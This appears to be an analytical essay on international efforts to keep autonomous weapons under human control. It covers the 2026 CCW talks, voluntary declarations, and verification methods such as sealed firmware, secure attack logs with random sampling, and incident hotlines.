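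"Involved" is a weak word, because a person who switches on an autonomous weapon and walks away has been involved. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), China's account was that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", which is stronger wording but doesn't mention military decisions. Either government could break the Shenzhen understanding and then deny that it had ever existed, so the understanding should hardly change anyone's belief about what either army will do.

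The United States launched the Political Declaration in 2023, and nearly 60 countries had endorsed it by late 2024, though not China or Russia. It calls for testing, training, senior oversight of high-consequence uses and the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. An early draft also called for human control over nuclear decisions, but the final version did not. GIGA Focus, a series from a German research institute, calls such voluntary measures "clearly insufficient" without treaty obligations and verification. That is true if the aim is to restrain adversaries, but shared testing standards may still prevent accidents among allies, who already mostly trust one another's intentions.

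Support from the largest military powers has also become less reliable. At the first summit on responsible military AI, in The Hague in 2023, both the United States and China backed a call to action. China declined to back the document from the next summit, in Seoul in 2024. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, Reuters reported that only 35 of 85 countries signed the principles, and that neither the United States nor China did. The principles were not binding, so a government avoided very little by refusing them. If even an insincere state would normally sign such a document, a refusal is more informative than a signature. Still, a state that refuses does not necessarily plan to automate decisions to use force, because it may simply dislike international declarations.

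### The word "negotiate" in Geneva

Talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) are the only ones that might produce rules that bind the major powers. The CCW is a United Nations treaty with 128 members that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. Its members have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years, but they decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

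Before the convention's review conference in November 2026, support for rules looked broad. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) found that the experts' draft captured areas where governments had converged. On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a United Nations resolution on the subject (Løvold, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, 2026). During the conference, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counted 98 states in favour of binding rules, including some that were only open to negotiating them, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

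*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how repeated changes weakened the text in the last hours.

| Time | What states would do |
|---|---|
| Earlier in the week | Negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mostly to specify existing law |
| About 2:00 on Saturday | "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
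| By 3:30 | "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Russia's delegation reportedly had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. The final mandate lets an expert group work on a text in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide afterwards whether the text should be binding. The Swiss president of the conference called this a "significant step forward", while the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. Løvold, who favours a treaty, concluded that serious states would have to look elsewhere. The headline of CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) is more hopeful than its summary, according to which opposition from the United States, Russia and Israel weakened the agreement.

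In the arguments that JURIST reports, Russia maintained that existing law already covers autonomous weapons, and the United States preferred voluntary norms. Neither mainly argued that the other would cheat, so distrust may not explain the result. A state might take either position because it feared its rivals and didn't want to admit it, or simply because it valued its freedom to automate. Better verification could persuade a state with the first motive, but not one with the second.

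The countries that want a treaty banning autonomous weapons could write one without the major powers, as others did when they banned anti-personnel mines in 1997. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states kept to the mine ban for years while an attack seemed unlikely, but in 2025 they decided to leave it because they feared Russia, which had never joined. Distrust of a state outside the treaty would put the same pressure on a ban on autonomous weapons, perhaps sooner, since Finns who distrust Russia are already slightly more favourable to military AI.

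### Software that changes after the inspectors leave

Verification is checking, by inspection or technical means, that a party keeps an agreement. Nuclear inspectors can often rely on physics. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) gives an example from the 1987 treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles. The banned Soviet SS-20 looked the same from outside as the permitted SS-25, but the two carried different arrangements of warheads. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons each missile gave off. Turning one missile into the other would have taken work that satellites or inspectors might have noticed.

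The only difference between a drone that waits for an operator's approval and one that doesn't may be a software setting. Even if an inspector read all of the drone's code, a technician could install an update the next day. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) describes a similar problem in data centres, where inspectors would find no physical trace that distinguishes forbidden computation from permitted computation. The report contrasts this with uranium, whose enrichment inspectors can measure.

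Engineers can partly close the gap by having an inspector record a digital fingerprint of the approved software and putting a sealed chip in the drone that blocks any software with a different fingerprint. But the drone's owner has the chip and plenty of time to attack it. The owner also has good reason to keep a rival away from the code, since inspecting it may show the rival where to attack in a crisis. Schwartz and Horowitz describe war games in which some players could hack the enemy's nuclear command system. Many did, and in one scenario between 11% and 21% of the groups with this ability launched a nuclear attack.

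Inspecting software also does not reveal whether officers have, in practice, handed decisions over to it. A program may have every approval screen that a treaty could require even if officers approve each target in 20 seconds.

Other measures can each supply part of the missing evidence.

| Measure | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Inspecting weapons and code | What a system could do that day | Later updates, and how officers use it |
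| Secure logs of attacks | Who approved an attack, and after how long | Attacks nobody logged, and approval without thought |
| Exchanging test results | How reliable a system is in agreed conditions | The settings an army uses in war |
| Channels for reporting incidents | What a government says about a strange event | Whatever it chooses to hide |
| Limits on visible hardware | How many weapons and control stations exist | Who decides when the weapons fire |

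Logs are the most promising of these for human control. Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, argues that secure records can help prove that people controlled attacks by armed uncrewed vehicles. Around 40 countries have armed uncrewed aircraft. In one method, after each attack, a device stores what the operator saw and did, and sends the same kind of fingerprint of that record to an international body. The fingerprint reveals nothing about the attack, but if the government later changes the record, it will no longer match the fingerprint.

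The body would then ask to see a random sample. If 1% of the attacks had no human approval, a sample of 100 records would have a 63% chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 300 would have about a 95% chance. The records show how long each approval took, so the sample could also expose 20-second approvals, which no inspection of the drone would reveal. A government could still cheat by programming a computer to imitate an operator or by leaving attacks out of the log. Missing attacks would be easier to detect than an imitated operator, because people on the ground would know they had been attacked.

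Gubrud and Altmann observed in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013) that agreements need compliance measures because each party fears that a violator will gain an advantage in war. In *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?* they propose combining evidence from actual use with routine inspections and national intelligence. They expect this to deter cheating because the military benefits are "uncertain and hypothetical". That was a fair description in 2013, but after years of drone war in Ukraine the benefits look much more certain, so the checks would have to be stronger.

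Visible hardware can give a rival government rough evidence of whether humans decide on attacks, and that evidence is difficult to fake. If an army has 1,000 armed drones and only ten operators' stations, and all the drones attack within an hour, each operator handles 100 attacks and has 36 seconds for each. A rival can conclude without seeing any code that people are not judging those attacks. But more stations would prove only that human control was possible. Limits on drones are also hard to enforce when factories can make them quickly and civilians fly similar ones.

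Many researchers on AI agreements focus on computer chips for a related reason. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) notes that software spreads easily and is hard to monitor, so most efforts to detect misuse have focused on hardware. The workshop report also points out that denying states technology doesn't affect what they do with the technology they already have. Training a large AI model takes thousands of specialised chips, so monitoring data centres could show who is training powerful models. It would show very little about whether a human or a program decides to fire, because a program that picks out targets can run on a computer small enough for a drone to carry.

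*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers inspections of military factories feasible within two to four years, and identifies lack of political will and secrecy as the main obstacles. It also warns that inspectors may struggle to look for weapons nobody has yet imagined. Inspectors already know about autonomous drones, so the greater difficulty there is telling which of two identical-looking drones is autonomous.

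Exchanging test results and reporting incidents are confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness and cooperation without limiting anyone's weapons. Fujimoto and Benz think these may work better than a treaty for now, since governments are still working out what they want from military AI and the technology changes faster than diplomats negotiate. A state that shares only its successes gives up nothing, so its rival should learn little from them. A state that admits how often its targeting software fails sends a more credible signal because the admission could hurt it, though it may also show an enemy how to fool the software.

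Incident channels are meant to keep governments from mistaking an accident for an attack. Johnson notes that leaders tend to see adversaries as more centralised and coordinated than they are. If a Chinese underwater drone rammed an American ship because of a software fault, Washington might assume that Beijing had ordered it. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and agreed rules in 1972 for avoiding incidents between their ships. In September 2026 the American government announced a channel with China for AI incidents, Axios reported. A message through such a channel can't prove that a collision was an accident, since an aggressor would claim the same. It may be believed if the drone then stops and withdraws, which its owner can arrange only if somebody can still control it.

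### Whether trust or verification has to come first

American policy has treated some trust as a condition of arms control. Fujimoto and Benz summarise the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review as saying that progress on verifiable agreements requires reliable partners and a foundation of trust. On this view, hostile governments will refuse to let inspectors in, suspect them of spying, and read every ambiguous finding as proof of cheating.

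*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) argues that states may refuse to limit their own AI because they can't trust others to do the same. Verification could therefore be crucial to reaching any agreement, though states that trusted each other would have little need for it.

The Cold War gives some support to the second view. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit long-range missiles while they were still enemies, because each could count the other's silos from space without sending inspectors. In the same year they joined a ban on biological weapons that had no inspections, and the Soviet Union used it as cover for a huge secret weapons programme. A laboratory that makes vaccines and one that makes weapons can look alike, much as a supervised drone and an autonomous one do. An agreement to keep humans in control would therefore have more in common with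 the biological weapons ban than with the missile agreement.

But the strictest inspections came later, with the 1987 missile treaty, after Gorbachev had begun to convince Reagan that Soviet aims had changed. This order fits Wheeler's argument that trust between leaders made intrusive inspections acceptable, though Gorbachev also badly needed to cut military spending.

The calculation about pledges shows why both views can be right. Suppose state A believes with probability b that state B is sincere, and that every sincere state would pass a given check. If B passes, A's belief rises to at least one half only if the fraction of insincere states that would also pass is no more than b / (1 − b).

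| A's belief before the check | Largest share of insincere states that can pass |
|---|---|
| 40% | 67% |
| 20% | 25% |
| 10% | 11% |
| 5% | 5% |

If there is some trust, even an unreliable check is enough to change A's choice. If there is almost none, the check has to catch about 19 violations in 20. That requires access to code, logs and command posts, which distrustful governments are the least likely to grant. Satellites avoided this problem because they needed no permission, but nobody has found a similar way to check whether an officer is thinking about a decision.

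AMC Insights (2026), from Uppsala University, reports that nearly 40% of arms control agreements have no oversight. It also describes a long decline in independent inspection since the 1990s, when 17 new agreements provided for it. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026. Negotiators on military AI therefore have to design more difficult checks than their predecessors did, for governments that have become less used to inspection.

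Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, suggests that states prepare for an agreement before it is politically possible. They would develop ways to inspect hardware without exposing secrets, and build an incomplete first system whose gaps they could close quickly once they had the political will. He is writing about the chips that train large models, but the advice also applies to logs. Two rivals could agree now on what a log of an attack should contain, and each keep its own logs without showing them to the other. If relations improved, or a drone sank the wrong ship, they would already have records to sample.
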